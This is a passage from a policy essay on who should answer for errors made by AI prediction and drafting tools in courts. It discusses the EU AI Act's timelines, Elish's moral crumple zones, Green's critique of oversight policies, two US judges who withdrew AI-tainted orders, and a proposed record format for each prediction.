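It is also unclear when the right starts to apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and the amendment did not postpone Article 86. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply to the administration of justice only from 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. A defence lawyer can argue that the right already exists, because Article 86 is in force and refers to a published list. A court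 can answer that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The lawyer's reading fits the wording of the starting dates better, but neither reading is certain.

The Act's separate duty to tell people that a high-risk system contributed to a decision about them is postponed until December 2027. Until then, a defendant may have a right to an explanation without being told that such a system was used. A court that wants to avoid the dispute can give notice and answer requests for explanations now.

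The Court of Justice of the European Union considered trade secrets outside criminal law in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), where a customer in Austria could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The judgment interprets the right of access in the EU's general data protection law. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which personal data it had used and how. If a company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy.

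The judgment does not bind criminal courts in their use of prediction tools, because that law does not cover criminal prosecutions and the case concerned a fully automated decision. The procedure would still suit a criminal case. If a supplier claimed secrecy, a judge other than the one passing sentence could inspect the disputed material and decide how much of it the defence may see, so the claim alone would not prevent disclosure.

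### A single judge who answers for everything

A rule that the judge is always responsible has clear advantages. The man in the shop case knows whose decision to appeal against, and does not have to prove which piece of software added violence to the summary. The judge also has a reason to read the medical report, because the tool's prediction of robbery would not excuse a mistake.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the main danger of such a rule in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.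 The pilots, who had little practice at flying manually in those conditions, lost control of the plane and received much of the blame.

Judges have more control than those pilots had. They can adjourn, ask for the medical report or ignore the prediction, and they don't have to respond within minutes. Their position is closer to the pilots' when they have 744 cases a year, or have to justify departures from the prediction to the people who decide on promotions. A court that sets such conditions reduces the judge's control, which makes it less fair to blame the judge for errors.

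In a courtroom, misplaced blame also harms later defendants. If the judge takes all the blame, the supplier can say that a competent judge would have noticed the bruise, and the summarising software will keep describing slight force as violence.

### Sharing responsibility without losing it

Sharing responsibility, by contrast, can let everyone avoid it. Wu and Lin found that the 206 system is so complex that, after a wrong sentence, the developer, prosecutor and judge can each blame the algorithm or one another. Wu and Lin see this as a serious problem for reforms meant to make Chinese judges more accountable.

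This happens most easily when several people share one vague duty to get the result right. Answering for an error can mean correcting it, explaining it, compensating for it or facing discipline, and the same person need not do all of these. In the shop case, the court would correct the conviction and the judge would explain it. The prosecutor would answer for not reading the medical report, the managers for buying the tool without testing it, and the developer for concealing a known weakness. The defendant would still only have to deal with the court, which could pursue the supplier under its contract.

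This division of responsibility works only if someone writes it down in advance. A purchase contract should require the supplier to disclose error rates for each common kind of prediction, report newly discovered faults and keep old versions available. Without those terms, the supplier can deny that it agreed to do so.

### Green's criticism of oversight policies

Even a perfect division of duties would assume that the person reviewing the prediction can do the job. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), in which he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. His argument has two steps:

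1. Research suggests that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that these policies expect of them.
2. Policies that rely on it therefore give false reassurance. They make flawed algorithms look acceptable, and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the people who operate the tools.

Green proposes replacing this reliance on individuals with oversight by institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned human review works. The public could then examine and approve the plan before the agency used the tool.

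The first step may be too general. Some reviewers do well, as the child-abuse screeners and a tenth of the bail judges did, and poor results under one arrangement do not show that every arrangement will fail. But the other bail judges did not do well, which supports Green's view that a court should have to prove that its review works.

A second reply is that institutional approval does not help the individual defendant. A committee that approves a tool cannot notice a bruise recorded in a medical report months later. This is a good reason to keep the judge, but not to rely on the judge alone, and Green's proposal still allows human review that is supported by evidence. The public approval he recommends could also become a formality, especially if the committee depends on the supplier's own figures.

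Under an ordinary oversight rule, the court starts using the tool and the judge has to catch its errors. Green's proposal would require the court to run something like the mock-file test before using the tool on any defendant. If staff missed the planted robbery predictions and managers used the tool anyway, the managers would be held responsible.

### Two American judges who withdrew orders

In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained errors after their staff had used generative AI. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges to explain. Their published replies, from Neals (2025) in New Jersey and Wingate (2025) in Mississippi, show how responsibility was assigned when the facts were fairly clear.

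| | Judge Neals | Judge Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Lawsuit by investors | Challenge to a state law on diversity programmes in schools |
| Who used AI | A law student working as an intern, with ChatGPT | A law clerk, with Perplexity |
| Errors | Invented quotations and wrong outcomes of cited cases | Wrong parties, a misquoted statute, and statements from four people who do not appear in the case |
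| Stated cause | "Human error" in releasing an early draft | "A lapse in human oversight" in posting an early draft |
| Main change | Written ban on generative AI in research and drafting | Independent review by a second clerk, with printed copies of cited cases |

The lists of errors come from Grassley's letters to Neals and Wingate. In both cases, the opposing lawyers had noticed the problems and told the court. They could do so because they had the orders and could easily look up the quotations. A defence lawyer who never sees a prediction cannot check it for errors, and looking up quotations would not reveal that a sentence is two months too long.

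Neither judge blamed the companies that made the software. Both wrote that ensuring accurate orders was their own job, but both also pointed to a subordinate's conduct. Neals stressed that the intern had acted without authorisation and against the policies of both the judge's office and the law school. Wingate wrote of taking "appropriate action to address the law clerk's conduct". The intern comes closer to Elish's description than the judge does. The intern chose to use ChatGPT and can fairly be held responsible for that, but the error reached the public because the office released the draft without its usual review.

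Neals had already banned AI orally, and the intern broke the ban. Putting it in writing makes it clearer but doesn't catch a draft written with AI anyway, though Neals also says he strengthened the review process. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors would rather see courts embrace the technology. Wingate's second reviewer checks every draft, however it was produced. Neither remedy fully addresses the original problem, since both offices had several levels of review and the drafts bypassed them. A filing system that blocked an order until a named person had confirmed the review would be harder to bypass.

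Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view so that nobody would cite them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* reports that Grassley had asked them to put the originals back on the record. They did not, although the clerks' offices kept copies, and a copy of Wingate's order remains attached to a motion in the case. Grassley has the better argument, because a court can prevent confusion by clearly marking an order "withdrawn" while still letting others study the mistake. Wingate had earlier called the errors "clerical", and readers can judge that description only if they can see the order.

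These were civil cases about drafting, so they do not show how a court would respond to a wrong predicted charge. They do support having one clear person to question about an error. Grassley knew whom to ask without investigating who had typed what, because each order carried a judge's name.

### The record to keep for each prediction

To find out later what went wrong, a court needs a record made at the time. The table shows a possible format, filled in as if the prosecutor had caught the error in the shop case.

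| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool, version and date | Charge predictor, version 4.2, 3 March |
| Who opened the prediction, and for what | The prosecutor, to choose the charge |
| Exact input | The full summary, including "used violence to escape" |
| Full output | Robbery 0.51, theft 0.47 |
| Known error rate | 30% of robbery predictions wrong where the injury is a bruise or less |
| Expert's view before seeing it | Theft; slight force to break free |
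| Evidence checked | Medical report, page 12; door camera, 14:06 |
| Decision and reasons | Theft; the summary overstates the push |
| Notice to the defence | 4 March, with the input, output and error rate |
| Later correction | Summary error reported to the supplier on 5 March |

The software can automatically record the tool, its version, the input and the output. The expert needs to write only their initial view, the evidence and their reasons, which should take a few minutes if they have done the checks. The system should lock each entry and date any correction. If the tool also predicts a sentence, that prediction needs a separate record, because a different person may have used it on a different day.

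The defence and the appeal court should be able to read the whole record of the case. Researchers and auditors can work with copies with the names removed. The supplier needs the fault report and enough of the input to reproduce the fault, but not the defendant's identity.

The EU's AI Act will require courts to keep automatic logs for six months, which is too short for this purpose. A man sentenced to 36 months for robbery could discover the bad summary in his second year in prison and find that the court had deleted the log. The court should keep the record at least until the sentence has ended and the case can no longer be reopened. The supplier should keep the old version of the model working for the same period, so that the man's lawyer can change the phrase about violence and see what the tool would have predicted.
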